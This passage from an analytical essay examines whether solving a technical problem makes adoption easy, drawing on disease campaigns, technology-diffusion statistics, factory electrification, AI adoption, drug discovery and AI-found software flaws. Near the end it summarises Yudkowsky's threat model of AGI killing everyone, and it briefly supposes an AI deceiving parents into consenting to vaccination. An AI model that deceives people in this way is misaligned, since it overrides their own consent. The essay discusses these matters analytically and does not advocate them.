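Finding the people who need help has been harder. Egypt had to test most of its adults to find those with hepatitis C, and smallpox workers had to carry pictures of the disease from market to market to find cases. Faster and cheaper tests make the search easier, but health services still have to hire people to do it.

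Technical progress did least to overcome political opposition and people's refusal to cooperate. Mbeki's AIDS policy in South Africa changed because campaigners took the government to court and other politicians turned against it. Families stopped hiding smallpox patients when health workers stopped taking them away. Better drugs or vaccines would have made little difference in either case.

### Why famous cases can mislead

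People remember smallpox because it was eradicated and early HIV treatment because the delay was a scandal. They mostly forget products that spread easily, such as penicillin for scarlet fever, and may never have heard of useful products that hardly anybody adopted. A few famous cases can therefore support almost any conclusion about delivery, depending on which ones a writer picks.

Every case here also begins with a product that worked. That leaves out failed searches, such as the search for an HIV vaccine, which has gone on for about forty years and cost billions of dollars. Looking only at successful products makes discovery seem easier than it is.

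Studies of many diseases at once avoid part of this problem by including every disease and country with suitable data, whether or not the story is memorable. Acemoglu and Johnson found that a new intervention cut deaths from a disease by an average of 24 per 100,000 people. The figure was still 18 when they left out tuberculosis, the largest killer, so one famous drug can't explain the result.

But their averages are also biased. They chose 15 of the most important infectious diseases, nearly all of which medicine learned to prevent or treat, so their study can't be used to estimate the chance that research will succeed. They also had to leave Africa out of the main sample because it had no reliable life expectancy figures for 1940. Countries without such figures probably also had the weakest health services, so the study may make delivery look easier than it was worldwide.

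## How fast and how evenly technologies spread

Famous cases can mislead, so some economists have tracked many technologies across many countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies of the past two centuries, including steamships, railways, cars and the internet. The adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, was 45 years on average.

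A lag of 45 years is weaker evidence than it looks that the remaining problems are hard, because of how economists estimate the lag and what they count as part of it.

### Dating an arrival nobody recorded

Few countries recorded their first steamship or telephone, so Comin and Hobijn had to infer when each technology arrived from later statistics, such as the tonnage of a country's merchant fleet. When a technology is new to a country, each improved version adds a lot to the little that is already there, so use usually grows quickly in percentage terms and then slows down. They could therefore infer that a technology had probably arrived recently if its growth was still slowing sharply, and long ago if its growth had settled to a steady rate.

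Without the adjustments for income and wages, their equation is roughly

ln *U* = *h* + *gt* + *b* ln(*t* − *T*),

where *U* is how much of the technology a country uses in year *t*, and *T* is the year it adopted the technology. The numbers *g* and *b* are the same for every country, while *h* sets the height of each country's curve. The last term adds about *b* ÷ (*t* − *T*) to yearly growth. If *b* is 1, a country that adopted cars in 1900 gets an extra 1/50, or 2%, in 1950, while one that adopted them in 1940 gets an extra 1/10, or 10%. The height doesn't affect this calculation, so a country that always has half as many cars as its neighbour can still have the same adoption date.

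In a 2008 draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn dated the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. They counted from an American steamboat patent of 1788, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

The method gave plausible and reasonably precise dates for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology in the draft. For another 394, it implied that a country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. Some of these countries had poor records, and in some African countries decolonisation or civil war had disrupted normal growth. The average therefore mostly describes countries with orderly statistics.

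### Newer technologies arrive sooner

The draft also found that when one technology was invented ten years later than another, the delay between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. The telegraph took 30 years longer to reach sub-Saharan Africa than the average country, but the most recent technologies took only one or two years longer.

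Part of this trend may be due to when the data end. Comin and Hobijn date the internet to 1983 and their figures end in 2003, so no country could show an internet lag of more than about 20 years, while a lag for steamships could be as long as two centuries. Still, nearly every country had some internet access by 2003, so most of the improvement is probably real.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of invention date. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), a study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended this research to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks took 2 years. Solar power took 56, longer than the telephone, because the study counts from the first silicon solar cell in 1954, when hardly anybody could afford one. For most of that time, engineers and manufacturers were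 still working to make solar power worth buying. An adoption lag can therefore include years of upstream work, and people who cite it as a measure of slow delivery wrongly count those years as delivery.

In the 2008 draft, differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries only 18%. This fits the view that the answer depends on the kind of technology, although some of the 54% reflects newer technologies arriving sooner. Governments can also change a country's position. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but after the Meiji restoration of 1868 began a period of rapid industrialisation, it adopted later inventions about as quickly as other rich countries.

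### Arrival and use

A country counts as having adopted kidney transplants once one hospital performs them, even if most patients live too far away to benefit. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, therefore used the height of each country's curve as well as its shape. The height measures how intensively a country uses a technology once it has arrived, after allowing for the country's income. They compared 139 countries with 17 rich ones, which they called Western although the group includes Japan.

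Over time, non-Western countries came closer to Western countries in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. According to the estimated trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a typical Western country and 79 to reach a typical country elsewhere, while one invented in 1970 took 12 and 16 years. Non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, but one from 1970 only 26% as intensively.

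The estimates for individual technologies are less tidy:

| Technology | Invention | Average lag in years | Use in a typical country, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
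| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The last column includes the Western countries themselves, so the real gaps are wider. It suggests that the gap opened mainly with the inventions of the late nineteenth century and may have narrowed a little since. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fitted better than a single drop around 1860, but it explains only about a tenth of the variation.

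*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier study by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, seems to contradict them. It found that for a typical technology, the differences between countries' levels of use shrink by about 4% a year, which would halve them in about 17 years. Both findings can be true, because late adopters catch up quickly at first, while they are still on the steep part of the curve, and intensity of use measures the gap that remains after that.

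This remaining gap has a large effect on incomes. Western countries had 1.9 times the average income of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the way technologies spread accounts for three-quarters of that increase. Adoption lags matter more in the nineteenth century, and intensity of use matters more in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why some countries use technologies so much less. They also assume that their 25 technologies are representative, although all of them were successful.

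Two centuries of evidence only partly support the argument that the remaining problems become easier once the technical problem is solved. Getting a working technology into a country at all has become much easier, but getting it used as fully as in the places that adopted it first has not. People who say a technology is "spreading" often cite evidence that it has arrived to support a claim about how fully it is used.

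Fink and colleagues are more hopeful about recent inventions. They found that developing countries' relative intensity of use fell with each newer technology up to 1990 but has risen since. By their measure, the average country in the study uses 4G networks 35% more intensively than rich countries do. But the only technologies after 1990 in their study are three generations of mobile network, and they count everyone within range of a signal as a user, including people without a phone. Coverage also can't exceed 100% of the population, so a figure of 135% of the rich countries' level must come largely from the allowance for lower incomes. For the internet, where the figures record actual use, they put the average country at 44% of the rich countries' level, no higher than Comin and Mestieri found.

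### Electric motors in old factories

Even a rich country with plenty of engineers can use a new technology only lightly for decades. The economic historian Paul David showed how this happened with electric motors in American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1919 motors still supplied only just over half of the power in manufacturing. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that for about three decades manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and the motors' share of power reached nearly 80%.

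In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts ran, and the building had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. Many owners who bought electric motors kept this layout and used each motor to turn one section of shafting, a system known as group drive.

The larger gains came with unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the whole factory. Devine (1983) concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* that electricity reduced the energy needed to drive machinery but, more importantly, let factories produce more with the same labour and capital. Owners who only replaced the steam engine got little more than the energy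 saving.

Owners had a good reason to wait. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David, who blamed the slow spread on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". An old factory, like a coal station that is already built, has to compete only on its running costs. So the new design spread mainly when firms were building anyway, as they were in the 1920s.

Politics also delayed electrification. Power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, when utilities grew into regional networks. They could do this partly because they had largely escaped regulation by individual towns.

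David and Wright credit motors with only part of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to prices, which gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work whatever powered their machines. Two facts still point to electricity as a cause. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have been something most factories shared. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their buildings and equipment.

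The electric motor needed little further invention, but architects, electricians and managers still had to work out how to design a factory without drive shafts, and much of that work was technical. Putting a motor in every factory in 1900 would have missed most of the benefit.

### Why the figures can get worse first

Redesigning a workplace costs money before it brings any in, so productivity can appear to fall just as firms adopt a powerful technology. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute this partly to a fault in the statistics.

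Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce goods worth $10 million a year. The firm buys AI software, and for two years ten workers only redesign procedures and train their colleagues. The other 90 produce $9 million a year. In the third year all 100 return to normal work, and the firm produces $11 million. If the ten workers had spent those two years building a machine, statisticians would have counted it as output, but they mostly don't count a better way of working.

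The table, in millions of dollars a year, corrects for this. It values the redesign at its cost of $1 million a year and assumes that this investment must later earn 20% a year, as a machine might.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the statistics | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Plus redesign work | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Minus return on earlier redesign work | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Corrected output | 10 | 10 | 10.6 |

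The official figures show productivity falling by 10% and then rising by 22%, so a graph of them looks roughly like a J. The corrected figures stay level and then rise by 6%. The official statistics therefore understate productivity while the firm is reorganising and overstate it afterwards.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after correcting for hidden investments related to computers and software, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. They inferred the size of these investments largely from companies' share prices. Share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investor optimism, so the true correction could be much smaller.

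Managers can also cite the J-curve to claim that a bad investment will bring benefits later, because a firm that spends two years on software nobody needs shows the same initial dip. Disappointing figures from a technology's early years are therefore poor evidence that it has failed or that it is about to succeed.

### AI in late 2026

ChatGPT has hardly any adoption lag by the economists' measure of arrival. Fink and colleagues report that the United States produced more than 70% of its traffic at launch in November 2022, but only about 25% a month later. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, or about one person in seven. Most of these people already had a phone and an internet connection, whereas cars and telephones had needed new roads and wires, and the basic version of ChatGPT was free.

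Official surveys of businesses give much lower figures. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, and 55% among large firms compared with 17% among small ones. In the US Census Bureau's survey in the summer of 2025, roughly one firm in ten said it had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The two surveys ask different questions, and business use has surely risen since. The differences between EU countries are striking because Romanian and Danish firms can access the same AI websites at the same time.

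These surveys also count a firm as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or has one employee who drafts letters with it. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for signs of deeper use by linking surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, the country at the top of Eurostat's list, to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their working time, but two years after ChatGPT's launch the records showed no measurable effect on earnings or hours. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the study is weak evidence of what they could do for the same workers now. It does show that a tool can be widely used without changing work much.

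Individuals, too, often leave a tool's best features unused. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. These models work through a problem before answering and were much better at difficult questions. The share rose to 7% within days of the launch of GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically. Like the twice-yearly HIV injection, the new product no longer relied on users to make a decision that most hadn't been making.

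### A case where everything was ready

American hurricane forecasters adopted AI much faster than most firms did. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025 and now ranks one from Google DeepMind among its best tools, according to the AFP report *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). On average, the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

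The center needed very little redesign. Its forecasters already compared the results of several computer models before issing each forecast, so DeepMind's was one more to compare. They already agreed to measure success by the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, which they could check within days. Broadcasters and emergency services already passed the center's warnings on to the public. This is probably the closest real example of the remaining problems being easy once the technical one is solved.

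Even here, forecasters may not be making full use of the model. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that the model had predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days. Forecasters would have done better by copying the model, but they couldn't have known that beforehand, and a model with an excellent average can still be badly wrong about an unusual storm. Better forecasts also leave other problems unsolved, such as how a family without a car can leave the coast.

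### Is AI a normal technology?

The most influential case that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. A "normal" technology in their sense can still be important, and they count electricity as one. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower process of people and institutions changing how they work. They expect this last process to take decades, citing the electrification of factories as a precedent.

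Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about how to interpret numbers like the 1.2 billion. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, a faster early uptake than personal computers had. They answer that most of these adults used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer cost far more to try than a free chatbot.

They also think that people will rightly be slow to rely on AI where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is a tool from the medical software company Epic meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in real use it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its warnings came after the doctor had noticed the problem. Hospitals can't check such a tool as easily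 as forecasters can check a hurricane forecast, which doesn't affect the hurricane's path. If a warning leads a doctor to treat a patient who then stays well, the tool may have prevented sepsis or raised a false alarm.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pointed out in their reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. This is good evidence that AI can reach workers quickly, but it is weaker evidence against David's mechanism, because a worker who uses a chatbot privately can speed up a task but can't rearrange the department. Their more serious objection is that AI could have enormous effects without spreading through the economy, if a few AI companies use it to speed up their own research. Those companies write the software, want the gains and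 don't need anybody's permission, so they resemble the hurricane center more than a hospital.

The two sides later wrote an essay together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built systems that could do nearly all the mental work people do, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They still disagreed about how likely such systems were to arrive soon.

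The surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor on the AI systems of 2024 and 2025, which reached people very quickly but changed their work slowly. We can't infer from these surveys how fast a more capable system would spread. Factory owners who adopted electric motors had to wait for people who could plan a better factory. An AI system that could plan the reorganisation itself would remove part of that wait, but the owner of a serviceable old factory would still have to decide that reorganising was worth the money.

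## Can AI solve the downstream problems itself?

The "once solved" argument is strongest for intelligence, because whoever solves that problem can use the solution to work on the others. A vaccine can't train nurses and an electric motor can't redesign the factory around it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might do both.

DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, began with the idea that AI could solve the remaining problems itself. In a conversation at Stanford introduced by McDowell (2026), co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled the plan he showed investors in 2010. Step one was to solve intelligence, and step two was to "use it to solve everything else". The plan confused the investors, but he was serious. IBTimes UK quoted him describing DeepMind as an Apollo programme for AI, but Richard Nelson used Apollo as his example of a triumph that did nothing for the slums.

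Hassabis was thinking mainly of science and medicine, and even he leaves a good part of "everything else" to people. He told the Stanford audience that once the technology works, "there's the economics question", followed by harder questions about how people should live, and he asked economists and philosophers to start on both. He also said that the benefits had to reach everybody and that the world urgently needed to work out how.

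### What a country of geniuses would wait for

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is a more careful version of the same hope. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It can work alone for weeks, order materials and direct experiments, and it runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". One of his examples of its intelligence was proving unsolved theorems, which AI systems now do.

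Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with each task. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and he expects the geniuses to run out of other things too. He lists five:

1. Speed: cells grow and patients recover at their own pace.
2. Data: physicists can't choose between some theories until somebody builds a bigger particle accelerator.
3. Complexity: nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
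4. People: laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, as happened with nuclear power.
5. Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light.

He thinks the geniuses would eventually get around some of these limits, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

For biology, Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He estimates that major discoveries, such as a new way to edit genes, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in the field. A small number of people make most of these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei concludes that a shortage of talent is holding back such discoveries,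 and that AI could make them at least ten times as often. This is plausible, although connections between facts always look easier to spot in hindsight.

He also expects clinical trials to get shorter, because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The statistics support him up to a point. Suppose a trial compares two equal groups, whose survival rates would be *p*₁ without the drug and *p*₂ with it. By the usual standards, each group needs about

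*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

patients. If the drug raises survival from 50% to 55%, that is about 1,560 patients. If it raises survival to 90%, 17 are enough.

However well a drug works, researchers still need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. A six-month trial also can't show whether a drug is safe to take for five years. Better laboratory models might eventually predict rare or delayed harms, but regulators would first want evidence that the predictions were right, which takes years to collect.

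Amodei's argument is weakest on what happens after a clinical trial. He writes that new medicines, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used", but statins and the cure for hepatitis C failed to reach most of the patients who needed them.

Later in the essay he is more cautious. He is "not as confident" that AI can deal with poverty and inequality as that it can invent things, because people constrain economies more than they constrain invention. He mentions corruption, weak institutions and patients who distrust a treatment that works. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, which would be far faster than the hepatitis C cure spread worldwide.

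Some of his reasons for hope are good. AI could plan eradication campaigns and supply routes better than people do, and a malaria vaccine that needed only one dose would be much easier to deliver. He also suggests spreading a genetic change through wild mosquitoes to wipe them out, which takes a few central decisions instead of treating millions of people one by one. Weinberg praised the IUD for similar reasons. But a woman decides for herself whether to use an IUD, while altered mosquitoes cross borders, so every country they might reach has a claim to be consulted, which makes the decision to release them very contentious.

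Amodei sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour the right side in matters of peace and democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict. His later *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) keeps the same definition of powerful AI but focuses on its risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for such power.

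The next month the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel put to Amodei the view that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption when the real problem is that the models can't yet do the work. On this view, a firm can set up an AI system much more easily than it can hire someone. According to the summary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, Amodei answered that Anthropic still had to do a lot of selling, and that adoption was fast but not infinitely fast. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, so he was not explaining away poor sales.

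If Amodei is right about biology, delivery becomes more important. In the earlier example of a vaccine that takes 30 years, if discovery and testing were cut to one year each, distribution would take 12 of the remaining 14 years. Unless AI also speeds up distribution, the people who do that work will determine how soon almost everybody gets the vaccine.

### What people expected from the genome

People have made promises this large about medicine before. In June 2000, President Clinton announced the first survey of the human genome and said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". He said it was conceivable that his generation's grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Francis Collins, who led the public half of the project, expected medical treatment to change completely within perhaps 15 or 20 years.

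Common diseases turned out to involve many genes, most of which change a person's risk only slightly. In 2010 Nina Paynter and colleagues tested 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease, in 19,000 women followed for about 12 years. The variants did not improve predictions of who would fall ill, but asking about family history did.

In 2016 the medical researchers Michael Joyner, Nigel Paneth and John Ioannidis argued in *JAMA* that the idea behind such promises had underperformed. The idea was that deeper knowledge of genes and cells, combined with information technology, would transform health. They thought research based on it kept getting funded without having to show results, and that funders should hold that research to account. They answered critics in *Underperforming Big Ideas in Biomedical Research-Reply* (2017). The 2016 article was an opinion piece,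 so it is better evidence that the promises were late than that they were false.

Some of the benefits have since arrived. The makers of Covid vaccines, for example, started from the virus's genetic sequence. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, which frees most patients with severe sickle-cell disease from attacks of pain. Scientists had known since the 1950s which protein was faulty and how. The treatment costs $2.2 million in the United States and requires chemotherapy and weeks in hospital. Most people with the disease live in Africa, where hardly any hospital could offer it.

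The comparison with AI is imperfect, because people still have to work out how to use the information in the genome, while Amodei expects AI to do that work too, as a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs the experiments. The comparison still gives a reason to distrust the forecasts about AI, because the people who expected most from the genome were excellent scientists, and they underestimated how many other things medical progress depended on.

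### From protein shapes to medicines

AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, is the best evidence so far for Hassabis's plan. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds in milliseconds, and what it does in the body depends largely on its shape. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take years. After about fifty years, researchers had recorded some 150,000 shapes, out of 200 million known proteins. In a conversation for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Hassabis and Manyika say that AlphaFold 2 solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chain in 2020.

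AlphaFold's results were easy to deliver. DeepMind put predictions for all 200 million proteins online for free, with a confidence estimate for each part. Biologists already looked up proteins in online databases, so they did not have to reorganise their work. Hassabis says three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold.

Knowing a protein's shape is an early step toward a medicine. Researchers must also know which protein to act on, find a molecule that acts on it without harming anything else, and show that patients get better. Hassabis founded another company, Isomorphic Labs, which aims to cut the search for the molecule from years to months. He says that if a drug cost tens of millions of dollars to develop instead of billions, the company could develop some for poor countries without needing a profit. That would help people with diseases that companies neglect because the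 patients can't pay. But lowering the cost that far would also require cheaper trials, which are expensive however quickly researchers design the molecule.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, shows that AI has made the early stages of drug development faster. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target protein and design the molecule, which the company says took about 18 months. Results from the first trial to test for a benefit in patients appeared about four years later, in 2025. The trial lasted 12 weeks and included 71 people. On average, the 18 on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the groups were small, so a much larger trial has to confirm it.

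Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of drugs developed with AI in 2024. Of the 24 molecules that had completed a first trial, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, clearly better than the usual rate. Of the ten that had completed a second trial, which tests whether the drug seems to work, four had succeeded, which is about normal. Ten is too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense if AI has become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body and is not yet much better than people at identifying which protein matters in a disease. In June 2026 Hassabis said that his industry should "actually cure cancer" instead of talking about it hypothetically.

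Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model this kind of search. A company ranks its candidates by their predicted chance of success and tests them in that order, until one works or the next isn't worth testing. If success is worth *V* and a test costs *c*, a candidate with a chance *q* is worth testing when

*qV* ≥ *c*.

Suppose a working drug is worth $100 million, each test costs $5 million, and chemists have 25 candidates that all look equally good, with a 4% chance each. No test is worth its cost, because 4% of $100 million is only $4 million. Then an AI system rules out 20 of the candidates and gives the other five a 20% chance each. Now the search pays. The chance that at least one works is

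1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%,

and the company needs 3.4 tests on average, so it spends about $17 million to gain an expected $67 million. Better predictions have turned a hopeless project into a good one.

The tests are no quicker than before. If each takes three years, testing five candidates one after another takes ten years on average. Testing all five at once takes three years but costs $25 million, because the company can't stop when the first one succeeds. If each test took six months, the one-by-one search would take only 1.7 years on average. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the gains from AI may not appear unless governments and companies also invest in testing. One way is to build laboratories where robots test the AI's suggestions and the AI learns from the results. This could work well for new materials. For medicines, it can speed up all the work that comes before testing in patients.

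### A proof and a patch

Mathematical results need almost no delivery, since they don't depend on patients taking a pill or a ministry granting approval. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, it included a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, and they may want to spend months understanding why it is true.

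In computer security in 2026, AI was just as impressive at the technical task, but the outcome was very different. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Finding flaws had been the limit on progress, but the company wrote that the limit was now how fast people could verify, report and fix them.

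Many of the flaws were in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in*, a newsletter, reports that maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws the project reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also counts less serious flaws and puts the total at 1,596 reports and 97 confirmed fixes by 22 May.

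These figures cover only the first weeks, so the share of flaws that maintainers eventually fixed must be higher. The average fix time of two weeks is too low, because a fix that needed three months could not yet be included. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company hadn't released enough detail for others to check its data, and denied that its model was better at finding flaws than other models. But he agreed that people had fixed almost none of the flaws.

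Finding more flaws can be of little use when maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. If they can fix 20 flaws a week and receive 100 reports, the backlog grows by 80 a week. A better model that doubles the reports to 200 makes the backlog grow by 180, because the maintainers still fix 20. The extra reports help only if the maintainers can tell which flaws are the worst and fix those first, so an AI system that ranked the flaws accurately would help them more than one that found twice as many.

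*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install fixes. In October the makers of PHP, a programming language behind websites all over the world, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Organisations everywhere scrambled to respond, mostly after the fixes were available. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction.

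Installing a fix can break things, because each organisation's computers differ and nobody has tested the fix on all of them. In November the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, lost an internal network for classified messages during what it called routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems, including the agency's, did "not come back up" after they were patched in response to the PHP alert. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the country's air traffic authority had failures in the same week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that neither the government nor the companies had found any evidence of a link or an attack, so only the agency's failure is used as an example here.

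AI will probably take over more of this work. It can already write many fixes, though the security researcher Justin Cappos told the same reporters that it was not quite as good at repairing flaws as at exploiting them. It can also test a fix on a copy of an organisation's system. People can speed up the remaining steps. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, now issues its regular updates every two weeks. But somebody at the bank still has to decide when to switch off the payment system to install the fix, and take responsibility if it doesn't restart.

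### What people still have to do

Much of what people call delivery is desk work. A vaccination campaign needs demand forecasts, delivery routes, grant applications, leaflets in six languages and a daily list of clinics that are running out of vaccine. AI systems can now do much of this. Amodei suggests that an AI could also help people claim everything a government owes them. It could have filled in the online form for British claimants who had to apply for Universal Credit, but the library would still have required proof of address until somebody changed the rule.

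AI can also replace scarce expertise. Since 2021 WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. This helps find patients in places without a radiologist, and finding patients has long been hard in medicine. Like the forked needle for smallpox vaccination, the software lets people with less training do the job, although someone still has to bring the X-ray machine to the village.

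Other steps take a fixed amount of time. Some tuberculosis patients need a six-month treatment, at least until researchers find a shorter one. Children need their doses weeks apart. People who remember a campaign that made children ill may take years to trust the next one.

Consent has value only if people give it themselves, but AI may help them decide. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A patient and well-informed AI system might therefore reassure many parents about a vaccine. But the participants had agreed to join a study, and parents who distrust the government may not want to talk to its chatbot. A system that persuasive could also talk people out of vaccination. If it deceived parents into agreeing, the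 children would be protected, but the parents would not have consented.

An AI system could draft a better budget than a finance minister, but the draft becomes the country's budget only when people with the authority to decide adopt it. Amodei doubts that governments will hand over their economic policy to an AI, and doesn't think they should. Governments could delegate many smaller decisions, such as which clinic gets the next delivery, as long as somebody can overrule the system.

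People who expect powerful AI soon should start with the work it won't speed up. Suppose it arrives in three years, and a health ministry has two five-year jobs, analysing its medical records and training nurses. If AI can do the analysis in a month, the ministry will have the results just after year three, whether or not its staff start today. If training still takes five years, nurses who start today will be ready in year five, and nurses who start when the AI arrives will be ready in year eight. The ministry should therefore start with the nurses. If the AI is late, the ministry will lose something by not having begun the analysis, but it will need the nurses in any case.

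## The argument in AI safety: alignment research or governance

People who work on AI safety divide their effort between alignment research and governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that determine who builds AI and how. The "once solved" argument holds that alignment deserves the effort because the other problems will be manageable once somebody solves alignment.

People argue for putting alignment research first from opposite premises. Some think alignment has to come first because it is much harder than anything else. Others think politics is harder, perhaps hopelessly so, and that technically gifted people should therefore work on alignment. They can't both be right about which problem is harder, and even if one of them is, it doesn't follow that another year of alignment work is the best use of anyone's time.

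### "Practically all of the difficulty"

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and was one of the first people to work on alignment. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he explained why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, to kill everybody. He would accept even a system that performs an enormous engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "Practically all of the difficulty", he wrote, lies in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty. He thought people who had managed that could probably get it under 5% with only slightly more effort.

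The remaining problems that Yudkowsky considered easy are also technical, although his claim sounds like the "once solved" argument. He was comparing a fairly safe system with a safer one, and he did not expect dealing with governments or companies to be easy. He thought that because chips are everywhere and methods keep improving, five other developers would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. An agreement among the big developers to hold back would only delay this.

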